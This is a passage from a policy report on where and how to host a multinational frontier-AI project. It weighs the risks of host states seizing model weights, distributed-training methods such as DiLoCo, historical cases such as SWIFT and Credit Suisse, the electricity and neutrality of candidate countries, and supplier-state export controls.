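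The General Assembly backed the majority's plan in 1948 by 40 votes to 6, but the plan could not take effect without the Soviet Union. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, and later talks among the six powers produced no agreement. No authority ever built the plants, so the case for dispersal has no practical evidence behind it.

### One-fifth of the chips, but all of the model

The argument works well for chips. If there are five equal sites, a host that seizes one has a quarter of the computing power its former partners still have. A training run that takes them three months would take the host a year. At the growth rate Abecassis and colleagues give for leading clusters, a factor of 1.9 a year, the host would start about two years behind, and it would fall further behind if nobody sold it more chips.

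The plan that MacAskill published with Forethought puts half of the computing power in one country and spreads the rest over eight others, with about 6 percent in each. If the country with half seized the site it hosts, it would have as much computing power as the other eight combined. In practice it would be ahead, because the eight could match it only if they all stayed together and could link their sites. If it also took one neighbor's site, it would have 56 percent. If it were the United States, it could add the many chips that American companies own outside the project.

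A host that starts with half of the project's computing power need not keep that share. If the total grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and all the new chips went to other countries, the host's share would fall to 26 percent after one year and 14 percent after two. The treaty could set this schedule in advance. The host would have the most reason to break the schedule early on, while it still had half, so the other sites should get their chips before the project finishes its first very capable model.

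If every site stores the whole model, however, adding host countries makes it more likely that one of them will take a copy of the weights. Suppose that each host has a 1 percent chance of seizing its site in any year. This is only a round number, set higher than the earlier estimates for foreign firms and for the headquarters of international organizations because a frontier model is a much more valuable target. The chance that at least one of *n* hosts takes a copy in a given year is then 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

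| Sites with the full weights | Some host takes a copy within a year | Within ten years | Chips lost in one seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | All |
| 2 | 2% | 18% | Half |
| 5 | 5% | 39% | One-fifth |
| 9 | 9% | 60% | One-ninth |

In every row, the partners lose an average of 1 percent of their chips a year. Adding sites replaces a rare total loss with more frequent partial losses. This is better for protecting chips but worse for protecting model weights, because one stolen copy of the weights is as useful as five.

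The table's figures hold only if the hosts act independently, which they probably wouldn't. If half of each host's risk instead came from a shared crisis, such as a war or the collapse of the treaty, in which all five seized their sites at once, the yearly chance that at least one host takes a copy of the model would fall from 5 percent to 3 percent. But the chance of losing every site in the same year would rise from practically zero to 0.5 percent. That outcome is close to what the planners of 1946 wanted, since each of the five hosts would have a fifth of the chips and a copy of the model, though members without a site would have neither.

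The table also uses the same risk for every host, although later sites may go to less reliable countries. If four hosts each have a yearly seizure risk of 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one will seize its site in a given year is about 2 percent. A fifth host with a risk of 3 percent raises this to about 5 percent, adding more risk than the other four combined. Partners who want to please another member by giving it a site should consider offering it something else.

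Dispersal may, however, make each host less likely to seize its site, because the host would gain less. A host that takes one of five sites gets fewer chips and can't deny the model to anyone, so *D* in the earlier inequality falls almost to zero. Five sites would expose the weights no more than a single site does if each host's risk of seizure fell from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. That is possible for a host that wants to deny the model to others, but unlikely for one that mainly wants to use it, because a fifth of a very large training cluster is more than enough to run a finished model.

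### Training a model in several places at once

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data, and after every step all the groups share their corrections to the model's weights so that they continue with identical weights. Within a building, they do this over very fast links, but the internet would be far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model of 671 billion weights this way over home connections, with upload speeds of 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years.

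Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo. It works as follows.

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data, for up to about 500 steps.
3. Each site sends the others only the total change in its weights.
4. The sites average these changes, update the model and start again.

In the original experiments, training across eight groups of chips produced models as good as ordinary training did while sending 500 times less data, though the models had at most 400 million weights. A version from January 2025, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the changes piece by piece while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. In another study that year, with models of up to 10 billion weights, the method did better relative to ordinary training as the models grew.

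A larger model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up roughly 2 terabytes. If the sites exchanged that amount at every ten-second step, each would need a link of 1.6 terabits a second. Exchanging it every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, would need only 3.2 gigabits a second. A newer transatlantic cable can carry hundreds of terabits a second, so governments could pay for either link.

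The best public evidence on how distance affects training comes from INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. The company Prime Intellect trained it in late 2024 on up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips at a time, spread over three continents. The chips spent about 96 percent of the time computing when all of them were in the United States, and about 83 percent when the run spanned the continents. Machines joined and left during the run, and for a joint project that flexibility may matter more than the lost speed. If a host seized one of five equal sites, the other four could continue at about four-fifths of the pace.

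AI companies have begun to train models across several sites at full scale, mostly because no single place can supply enough electricity, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centers in 2023. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected a new site near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,100 kilometers away, with dedicated fiber so that both could work on the same model. Both sites use a design called Fairwater. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists an analysis that found a Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles.

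Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, sketches a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI still expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. That forecast is about what is convenient for companies, which would rather deal with one site than twelve, but governments that want to limit each other's power have a reason to accept the inconvenience.

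All this supports Abecassis and colleagues' confidence in distributed computing more than the Centre for Future Generations' doubts about it. The main reservation is that the sites in the largest known runs all belong to one company, usually in one country. Nobody has shown that sites under several governments, with different chips, suppliers and security rules, would work together as smoothly.

However, DiLoCo does not protect the weights, because every site has the complete model throughout the run and gets a better version each time the sites combine their results. A host that waited until the last week could seize a nearly finished model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, has the same weakness. Distant sites can generate attempts with little communication, but each needs an up-to-date copy of the weights. Transformer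 warns that a shift toward reinforcement learning could also make training harder for governments to track.

### Cutting the model into parts

The partners could instead give each country only part of the model. A large language model consists of layers, often a hundred or more, and each layer passes its results to the next. With four sites, each could store a quarter of the layers. A host that seized one site would have only a quarter of the model, which can't produce answers without the rest.

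Splitting the model across four sites adds delay. To write one token, the model has to run through all its layers, so the signal visits the four sites in turn and then goes back to the first to start the next token. If each of these four links takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spends 40 milliseconds traveling, and one stream of text can't exceed 25 tokens a second. If the chips also need 20 milliseconds per token, the limit drops to about 17.

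Light covers about 200 kilometers of fiber in a millisecond, so a link of 10 milliseconds can be up to 2,000 kilometers long. Four sites within Europe would easily fit that limit. A signal would take about 0.3 seconds to travel around a ring through the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, which allows about three tokens a second. Dividing the model would therefore suit a European partnership much better than one with members in the Pacific.

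People read about five or six tokens a second, so 25 is fast enough for conversation, but it is slow for a model that reasons at length before it answers. At that speed, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 67 minutes. Software can raise the limit by having a small model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single trip. If each trip yielded three tokens on average, the limit would rise to 75 tokens a second.

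The limit applies to each stream, not to the whole service, because the sites can work on thousands of requests at once. The largest Llama 3.1 model passes 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes, from layer to layer. Ten thousand simultaneous streams at 25 tokens a second would put about 66 gigabits a second on each link, which a dedicated fiber can easily carry.

Training a divided model requires more traffic, because results travel forward through the layers and corrections travel back for every token. Pluralis, a company that works on decentralized training, reported in 2025 that it could compress this traffic by up to 99 percent. It trained models with billions of weights over links as slow as 80 megabits a second. Those models are tiny by frontier standards, but a government project could use much faster links.

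Dividing the model also lets any one host shut it down, because the model needs all four sites to run. If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of stopping in a given year, the chance of an interruption is about 4 percent a year. The partners could cut this to about 0.04 percent by storing each quarter of the model at two sites in different countries, since the service would then stop only if both sites with the same quarter stopped in the same year. But they would need eight sites, and any backup copies of the whole model would still need protection, for example with threshold keys.

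A host that seized a quarter of the model's layers could also try to train replacements for the rest. This would probably cost less than training a whole model from scratch, though it is unclear how much less. Two hosts could also combine their parts. Even an honest host would process every request that passed through its layers, and researchers have recovered users' text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. Members might therefore not want to send secret questions around the ring.

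### SWIFT: two copies and one subpoena

The payments network SWIFT ran into problems because it kept a full copy of its data in a second country. SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels, owned by banks around the world, that carries their payment instructions but not the money. In 2001 it had one operating center in the Netherlands and another in Virginia. Each stored all the messages for 124 days so that the network could keep running if the other failed. A payment from Paris to Madrid therefore left a record in the United States.

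A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena these records from SWIFT to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT's American branch had to obey. By 2006 it had received 64 subpoenas, covering large blocks of messages rather than named suspects. Belgian law protected the same data, but the Treasury didn't need anything from Belgium or the Netherlands because the copy in Virginia was complete.

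SWIFT did win limits on the Treasury's access. The Treasury could search the records only in connection with terrorism, an outside firm audited the searches, and SWIFT's staff could stop any search that looked improper. According to the New York Times, SWIFT's executives considered pulling out in 2003 but stayed after senior American officials appealed to them and agreed to more controls. SWIFT told its central bank overseers about the arrangement, but most of the banks that owned SWIFT, and their customers, didn't know about it.

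The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the program in June 2006, nearly five years after it began. That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law. Belgium and the United States each had legitimate authority over SWIFT, but their demands conflicted, and SWIFT had complied with the US subpoena.

The technical remedy was to stop storing every message at every center. In 2007 SWIFT decided to build another center in Switzerland and divide its traffic into zones. From the beginning of 2010, it stored messages sent within Europe only in the Netherlands and Switzerland, out of reach of a subpoena served in Virginia. The change took more than two years and did not affect the records that the Treasury already had.

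American officials did not want to lose the European data, and several European governments had found the resulting tips useful. The two sides signed an interim agreement in November 2009. The European Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, mainly over privacy. In July it approved a revised agreement by 484 to 109. Since August 2010 the Treasury has sent its requests to SWIFT with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency, which must confirm that they are justified and as narrow as possible. In 2011 Europol's data protection inspectors found that it had approved every request, even though some were too vague to check properly.

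After reports in 2013 that the US National Security Agency had also spied on SWIFT directly, the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the European Commission kept it in force. The new center had changed the terms of American access without ending it. Before 2010 the United States could order a company on its territory to hand over the data, but afterwards it had to negotiate with the EU and accept a European check, however weak.

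A joint AI project could divide its records of who asked the model what in the same way, storing each member's records only in countries that the member accepts. It couldn't divide the weights like this, because each site that runs the model needs all of them, unless the partners split the model across sites and accept the delays. SWIFT could separate European payments from American ones because each message is useful by itself. SWIFT's experience also weakens the 1946 planners' hope that a host's move against a site would warn everyone else. The United States used the site in Virginia for years while it kept running normally, and most of SWIFT's owners didn't notice.

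### The price of more sites

More sites would cost more, but not so much that partners who feared a seizure would refuse to pay. The Centre for Future Generations' budget of €31.5 billion includes €4.5 billion for staff. If a fifth of the staff budget pays for the guards, technicians and managers that any site needs regardless of size, four additional sites would add €3.6 billion. If distance also wasted 4 to 17 percent of the chips' time, as it did for INTELLECT-1, the lost time would be worth another €0.5 billion to €2.2 billion on superchips costing €13 billion. Together, these costs would equal 13 to 18 percent of the budget, not counting cables.

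Splitting the data center across five sites would give the partners more countries to choose from. Each site would need 94 megawatts instead of the plan's full 470, and many more grids can supply the smaller amount.

Weaker security is the more serious drawback. Every site with the full weights needs its own trusted administrators, and a spy or hacker only has to get into the least secure site. Thieves don't need a host government's help, so the risk of theft is in addition to the figures in the table. Even if guards in five countries were trained to the same standard, they would answer to five governments with different vetting rules and intelligence services.

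Each new host also gains milder forms of leverage over the project, such as delaying permits or issuing secret orders. If each of five hosts had an independent 5 percent chance of starting a serious dispute in a given year, the project would face at least one in 23 percent of years. A dispute could stop the whole project if the model were divided among the sites, but with DiLoCo it would at worst remove one-fifth of the computing power, and the partners could wait for it to be resolved.

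A project with sites in several countries is still subject to the law of the country where it has its legal seat, and a powerful outsider can still put pressure on it. In March 2012 SWIFT cut off about 30 Iranian banks because the EU, whose law governs it, ordered it to. It later reconnected many of them, but in November 2018 it suspended some again under threat of American sanctions, although the EU wanted Iran to keep its access. SWIFT's Dutch and Swiss data centers didn't protect it, because the United States was threatening the organization itself.

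A sensible compromise would be to spread the chips more widely than the finished model. All five sites could help with training, and the partners could then erase the weights at three and run the model only at the two with the most trustworthy hosts. On the figures in the table, this would cut the yearly chance of losing the finished weights from 5 percent to 2 percent. The other three sites could run smaller models and start training the next large one. The plan is weakest at the end of the training run, when all five hosts have a nearly finished copy and the other partners can't be certain that the three hosts will erase theirs.

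## Comparing candidate host countries: power, neutrality and dependence on suppliers

The partners need governments that are willing and able to host their sites, whether they build one or five. The table compares five candidates. Switzerland and Austria already host neutral organizations, Norway is the Nordic example, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore, and developers are building a 5-gigawatt AI campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

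| | Switzerland | Austria | Norway | Singapore | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use per year | 58.0 TWh | 71.5 TWh | About 138 TWh | Below 76 TWh | About 160 TWh |
| Share a 1 GW site would add | 15% | 12% | 6% | Over 11% | 5–6% |
| Share a 5 GW site would add | 76% | 61% | 32% | Over 58% | About 27% |
| Military position | Neutral | Neutral, in the EU | In NATO | No alliance, close to the US | Hosts US and French forces |
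| Sanctions on Russia since 2022 | Most EU measures | All EU measures | Nearly all EU measures | A few of its own | None |
| Legal checks on the government | Independent courts, but wide emergency powers | Independent courts | Independent courts, full compensation for takings | Reliable commercial courts, no constitutional right to property | Few |
| US chip rule of January 2025 | Capped | Capped | No cap | Capped | Capped |

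The last row refers to a US rule that would have limited exports of AI chips country by country. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. It is still a useful record of which countries the US government was willing to trust with very large numbers of chips.

### Electricity

A one-gigawatt site that runs all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The data center Belfield envisaged for 2030 would draw five gigawatts, or 43.8 TWh a year. The Centre for Future Generations' 470-megawatt system would need 4.1 TWh a year, about 7 percent of Switzerland's electricity use.

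Switzerland would struggle to supply a one-gigawatt data center. According to the Swiss government's *Slight rise in energy consumption in 2025* (2026), the country used 58.0 TWh of electricity that year and generated 67.5 TWh. The data center would use nearly all of the difference, and the real surplus is smaller because pumped-storage plants and transmission losses consume part of it. Generation had also fallen by about 13.5 TWh in a single year, which is more than the data center would need annually.

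Austria's supply depends just as heavily on the weather. *Stromstatistik 2026* (2026), from the electricity industry association Oesterreichs Energie, shows that the country exported 6.8 TWh more than it imported in 2024. In 2025 hydropower output fell by a quarter, and Austria had to import 4.1 TWh more than it exported. A site that looked affordable in a wet year would run on imported electricity in a dry one, mostly from Germany and the Czech Republic, which would give those two countries some leverage over the project too. The grid is also under strain, and its operator, APG, had to adjust the output of power plants on 215 days in 2025 to relieve overloaded lines.

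Norway is in a much better position. It produced a record 161 TWh in 2025 and had a surplus of 23 TWh, according to the Norwegian energy directorate's report *Status og utvikling i kraftsystemet 2025-2030* (2026). In an average year the surplus is about 15 TWh, enough to supply 1.7 gigawatts nonstop, and in the tightest hours about 2.6 gigawatts are available. Norway could therefore power a one-gigawatt site soon, but a five-gigawatt site would need many new power plants. Sweden uses about as much electricity as Norway. Over the twelve months covered by Statistics Sweden's *Monthly electricity supply*, it exported 29 TWh more than it imported, enough to supply 3.3 gigawatts nonstop.

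Most of Norway's cheap power is in the north. Wholesale prices in the southwest were more than seven times those in the north in 2025, according to Statistics Norway, partly because the transmission lines between the two regions have too little capacity. A northern data center would use electricity that is hard to sell elsewhere, while a southern one would compete with households for power. Since October 2025, Norwegian households have been able to choose a fixed price, and the state pays the difference when the market price is higher. By February 2026, the scheme covered about 55 percent of household consumption. A southern data center would raise the cost of this subsidy by pushing up the market price, which would give the state a fiscal reason to restrict it.

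Singapore's peak demand is 8.6 gigawatts (Lim, 2026, *Inside Singapore's new five-year energy plan*). The country would use about 75 TWh a year if demand always stayed at that peak. Its shares in the table are therefore minimums, and the true ones are probably close to Switzerland's. The government expects the peak to reach between 9.9 and 13 gigawatts by 2031. Even at the top of that range, a five-gigawatt site would take more than all of the growth. Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of the electricity they used, and its 2024 plan for the industry offered only about 300 additional megawatts in the near term.

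Singapore generates 95 percent of its electricity from imported natural gas (Liang 2026, *Electricity tariff to rise significantly from July despite Iran deal*). The price increase Liang reports would hardly affect a project that spends less than 5 percent of its budget on energy, but an interruption in supply would be serious. Much of the gas comes by pipeline from Malaysia and Indonesia, and either could reduce the flow, so partners who chose Singapore for its steady government would also depend on its neighbors.

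The UAE has the most room of the five for a very large site. Its four nuclear reactors at Barakah produce about 40 TWh a year, roughly a quarter of the country's electricity, and a five-gigawatt data center would use slightly more than the reactors produce. The government can also build power plants quickly, with its own gas and plenty of land for solar panels. If electricity were the only criterion, a Gulf state would be a better host than any neutral country in Europe.

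Splitting a cluster into smaller sites makes it easier to choose host countries. Switzerland could not host a five-gigawatt cluster, but it could plausibly host one gigawatt of it if Norway, Sweden and two other countries hosted the rest.

### What neutrality commits a state to

Neutrality mainly imposes duties during other countries' wars. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state may not give troops or weapons to either side and must prevent both from using its territory. These rules don't protect foreign property in peacetime, and even in war they allow some seizures. If a country at war has requisitioned a neutral's railway cars, the neutral may keep and use an equal amount of that country's railway equipment, but must pay compensation.

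The conventions' closest equivalent to a rule on data centers is their rules on communications. A neutral country may let countries at war use telephone and telegraph cables in its territory, but if it restricts one side, it must restrict the other. It may not let either side run a military radio station there that is closed to the public. A shared AI model could resemble either the cables or the radio station. If a member went to war and used the model to plan operations, a neutral host might decide that it had to cut off every member in the fighting.

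Switzerland has applied its neutrality to goods sold long ago. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany wanted to send Ukraine anti-aircraft ammunition it had bought from a Swiss manufacturer, but it needed Swiss permission, and the Swiss government refused. A defense ministry that expects to use the joint model in wartime would therefore be better off with a site in an allied country.

A neutral host is useful to two rivals only while both accept that it is neutral, and economic sanctions can end that acceptance even though the law of neutrality permits them. On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Swiss government adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia. Russia added Switzerland to its list of "unfriendly" countries. That August, it refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral, which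 Switzerland disputed.

On September 27, 2026, Swiss voters rejected a popular initiative to write "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. Nationally, 70.1 percent voted against it (New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026)), and so did every canton (Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026)). According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, the proposal would have barred sanctions against countries at war unless the UN had imposed them, though Switzerland could still have stopped others from evading sanctions through its territory. It would also have barred cooperation with military alliances except when Switzerland was under attack or about to be. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that Switzerland remained neutral and would keep deciding about sanctions case by case.

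This result is reassuring for a project of European states and their allies, because the host will probably side with them in a crisis. But if the project included China, Beijing would have to assume that Switzerland might join Western sanctions against it, for example during a war over Taiwan, and that the sanctions could cover computing time.

Austria has less freedom than Switzerland. Its constitutional law of October 1955 forbids it to join military alliances or allow foreign military bases, so partners could not guard a site there with their own soldiers. But Austria has belonged to the EU since 1995 and has to apply its sanctions. It can veto new sanctions, which need unanimity, but it has not blocked the main ones against Russia.

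No Nordic state is neutral any more. Norway, Denmark and Iceland were founding members of NATO in 1949. Finland and Sweden stayed out for decades, and Sweden had avoided wars and alliances for more than a century before that. Both applied in May 2022, twelve weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. A data center's buildings last for decades, so partners who choose a host for its neutrality are relying on a policy that the host could change faster than they could move out.

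### The Credit Suisse weekend

Switzerland's reputation for protecting property is one of the main arguments for hosting there. But its government can do a great deal in an emergency without first asking parliament, as it showed in March 2023. Customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, then the country's second-largest bank, and the authorities feared it would fail when markets opened on Monday. On Sunday, March 19, they announced that its rival UBS would buy it for 3 billion francs.

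The Swiss constitution lets the Federal Council, the seven-member government, issue temporary emergency ordinances against serious threats to public order or security. The ordinance for Credit Suisse allowed its merger with UBS to go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The financial regulator, FINMA, then ordered Credit Suisse to write off a class of bonds worth about 16.5 billion francs. Investors had bought these bonds knowing they might lose everything if the bank got into serious trouble. But bondholders normally expect shareholders to lose their money first, and Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs.

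Parliament had little say. A delegation from its finance committees approved the state's guarantees for the deal. The lower house voted in April to reject those guarantees, but the vote had no legal effect because the government had already committed the money.

Bondholders around the world went to court. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off was unlawful because the conditions in the bond contracts had not been met and the emergency ordinance was not an adequate legal basis for such a serious interference with property. The court did not decide whether or how the investors would be repaid. FINMA and UBS took the case to the Federal Supreme Court.

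This was a real check on the government, but it came two and a half years after the order, compared with 55 days for the American steel companies in 1952. A delay that long would take up most of an AI chip's useful life, and the host could run a seized model throughout. The case also shows that an ordinance could suspend partners' voting rights over a weekend, even if their joint company had careful rules for major decisions.

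Immunity would help, since neither the ordinance nor FINMA's order could lawfully apply to an international organization with protections like CERN's. But the security exception in Switzerland's usual host agreements would probably cover a very capable model. Swiss courts normally follow a treaty over a conflicting statute, but since a 1973 judgment of the Federal Supreme Court they have followed the statute when parliament knowingly departed from the treaty, unless the treaty protects human rights.

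The other candidates also have gaps in their legal protections. Austria's courts generally give a treaty the same rank as an ordinary statute, so a later statute can override it in domestic law. Norway's constitution guarantees full compensation for expropriated property, but the partners would rather keep the model than be compensated for it. Singapore took much of its constitution's section on rights from Malaysia's but left out the right to property, because the government wanted to acquire land cheaply for housing and industry. It now pays market value for land, and foreign companies trust its courts in commercial disputes, but this trust depends on policy. In the UAE, hereditary rulers control the federal government and the parliament is only advisory, so the value of an agreement with the project would depend mainly on the rulers' interest in keeping it.

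### Russia's money in Brussels

Most of the Russian central bank reserves frozen in the EU were in Belgium because Euroclear, which an American bank founded in 1968, is based in Brussels. Euroclear keeps records of who owns bonds and shares and handles the payments on them. Russia's central bank had put part of its reserves into European government bonds and held them through Euroclear. On February 28, 2022, the EU banned transactions with the central bank's reserves, which froze about €210 billion across the Union, including around €190 billion at Euroclear.

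As the bonds matured, Euroclear would normally have passed the repayments on to Moscow, but sanctions kept the cash on its books. Euroclear invested the money and earned billions of euros in interest. Russia had no right to this interest under Euroclear's terms, and in 2024 the EU began taking most of the profit for Ukraine. Belgium also collected well over a billion euros a year in tax on Euroclear's earnings. The host and its allies thus profited from the asset for years without taking ownership of it.

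By late 2025 several governments wanted to go further and use the cash itself for a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium resisted most strongly. Prime Minister Bart De Wever argued that Belgium could owe Russia the whole sum if a tribunal later ruled against it, and noted that a 1989 investment treaty between Belgium, Luxembourg and the Soviet Union was still in force. He also worried that other countries would move their reserves out of Euroclear. In December 2025 the EU's leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the financial markets instead.

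The earlier inequality fits Belgium's behavior fairly well. Euroclear holds more than €40 trillion for its customers, about two hundred times the Russian deposit, so *H*, the value of remaining a trusted host, was very large. *P* was also large, because Russia could sue and retaliate against European companies. A country with a single AI data center and no other foreign deposits would have no comparable business to protect.

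But Belgium's caution didn't get Russia its money back, because the freeze was an EU decision. Until December 2025, all 27 governments had to renew it every six months. That month the EU used an emergency provision of its treaties to extend the freeze indefinitely by majority vote, so a single government friendly to Russia can no longer end it. Partners who choose a host in the EU are therefore also exposed to decisions by the whole Union, which can act by majority in some emergencies. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, froze more than 7 billion francs of the Russian central bank's assets under its own law.

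Russia lost access because it invaded its neighbor, and most governments that might join an AI project would approve of the freeze. They may even want a treaty that allows them to do the same to a member that attacks another. For depositors, the case shows only that a host can deny an owner any use of its property for years without taking title to it. An owner of money loses some interest and flexibility during a freeze, but the owner of an AI model would lose most of the model's value.

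### Defending the building

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Another drone landed near an Amazon building in Bahrain and damaged it. The attacks damaged the structures, cut the power and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Banks and payment companies in the region reported outages.

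Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones with separate buildings and power, so that customers can keep working if one fails. In the UAE, the drones disabled two of the three zones at once, and services designed to survive the loss of one zone failed. Amazon warned that repairs would take a long time and told customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

On the pessimistic reading, these strikes show that the Gulf is the wrong place for the world's most valuable computers. The UAE has some of the best air defenses anywhere and shot down most of what Iran launched. But a drone of this kind costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a large AI site costs tens of billions. The planned Abu Dhabi campus covers 26 square kilometers, and its generators, cooling plant and power lines are more exposed than the chips, so an attacker can stop the site without hitting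 any servers.

Supporters of hosting in the Gulf can point out that only a few of the many hundreds of drones reached a data center, and that customers with copies in other regions recovered quickly. Iran also had reasons to attack that might not apply to a joint project. Amazon is an American company, and both countries host American forces. On this view, governments should go ahead with sites in the Gulf but build them with stronger roofs and add more spare capacity.

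The pessimistic reading fits a frontier cluster better, because an online shop can switch to servers in Frankfurt within hours, while a project with one huge training cluster has no other cluster to switch to. A joint project that included the United States would also be at least as tempting a target as Amazon. The attack weakens the case for a smaller Gulf site in a dispersed project less, because the project could lose that site and keep training elsewhere.

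Other places are safer from drones, but rivals might still attack a project they feared. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. They recommend building data centers far from cities so that such an attack would kill fewer people. Northern Norway fits this advice, but Singapore doesn't because it is a city.

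Norway has already hosted a plant that other countries fought over. In the 1930s Norsk Hydro began using cheap hydropower at Vemork, west of Oslo, to make heavy water, which scientists later wanted for nuclear reactors. In March 1940, while Norway was still neutral, a French agent arranged to take the entire stock of about 185 kilograms out of the country. Germany invaded the next month and seized the plant. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up its heavy-water cells in February 1943. Production resumed within months, and American bombers attacked the plant that November.

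Neutrality didn't protect the plant, and after the invasion the former owner's allies became the main danger to it. The heavy water escaped capture because the stock was small and somebody moved it in time. Lew Kowarski, who later helped to plan CERN, was one of two scientists who brought it from France to England that June. For an AI project, the weights correspond to the heavy water and the cluster to the plant. The partners should therefore have a rehearsed plan for getting the weights out and erasing the local copies, wherever the site is.

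Norway has NATO's promise of collective defense, but it also has a land border with Russia in the far north, where its electricity is cheapest. Switzerland and Austria have no such promise, but they are almost completely surrounded by NATO members and each other, so an invading army would have to cross another country first. That would do little to stop missiles. Singapore has a well-equipped military for its size and close ties with the United States, but its territory is smaller than New York City.

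### What supplier states control

A host country controls the land, but the chips, the software and often the operator come from other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of operators. It uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States to record the nationality of the company that runs each one.

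American companies ran 18 percent of these projects by count but 48 percent by investment, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing power. American projects were therefore larger than average. Among projects that sources described as meant for AI, the American shares were 27 percent by count and 56 percent by investment. Chinese companies ran 5 percent by investment, though China publishes little about its own sites.

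These numbers have wide margins of error. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest recent projects, and don't identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. Among projects with a known operator, the American share by value was about 75 percent. Domestic companies accounted for only 11 percent of the total. Every project whose AI chips are known had American-designed ones.

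The operator's nationality matters because a government can give its own companies orders about what they do abroad. Richardson and colleagues use an estimate that 54 percent of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 percent of the rest, the US government could claim authority over about 76 percent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The figure would be higher for AI chips. If 75 percent of AI computing capacity is on American soil, as Abecassis and colleagues estimate, and American companies run 56 percent of the rest, the total is about 89 percent. The researchers stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control, because the host country, the company and existing treaties can all obstruct it.

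A joint project could avoid American operators by employing its own staff, but avoiding American chips would be much harder. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and it has since extended the controls to other countries. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Chipmaking machines come mostly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which all restrict their export.

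The withdrawn rule of January 2025 treated neutral countries as riskier than allies, and a future US administration could do so again. The rule let 18 allies and partners, among them Norway, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands, buy chips without a national limit. Switzerland, Austria, Singapore and the UAE were in a large middle group, capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027 unless a company obtained special authorization. The 200,000 superchips in the Centre for Future Generations' plan contain 400,000 AI chips, about eight times that cap.

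Even without a kill switch, a supplier state could hurt the project by refusing to sell it new chips. The existing machines would keep working but would soon fall behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the computing power of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than their cost. At that rate, a project that began level with the leaders would have 40 percent of their computing power after one year and 16 percent after two. Dependence on suppliers also restrains the host, because a small country that seized the site would probably get no more chips. This dependence protects the partners as long as the suppliers are on their side, but it becomes a threat when a supplier outside the project wants it to fail, or when the largest member is also the supplier.

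### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the United States used its export controls on finished AI models as well as chips. The AI company Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 for general use and a related model, Mythos 5, to selected customers. On June 12 the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

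The government worried that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign nationals.

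Two weeks later the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners," according to Fortune (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and foreign users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its future models for testing before release.

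Customers abroad lost the service within hours, with no warning and no right to a hearing, and American institutions got access back first. The interruption was short, and the government may have had good reasons for caution. But a joint project that hired an American company to build its model, as MacAskill proposes, could receive the same order. Under his plan, this would shut the citizens of eight of the nine founding states out of a model they partly owned, even at company-run sites in their own countries.

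The partners could use the treaty to reduce the risk of the United States cutting off the project. The United States could promise not to apply export controls to the project's chips, software and weights within agreed uses, and to settle disputes before cutting off access to any of them. The organization should also hold its own copies of the code and employ enough engineers from other countries to run the model if the Americans had to leave. An American president could still break the promise, but the other members could keep working during the dispute.

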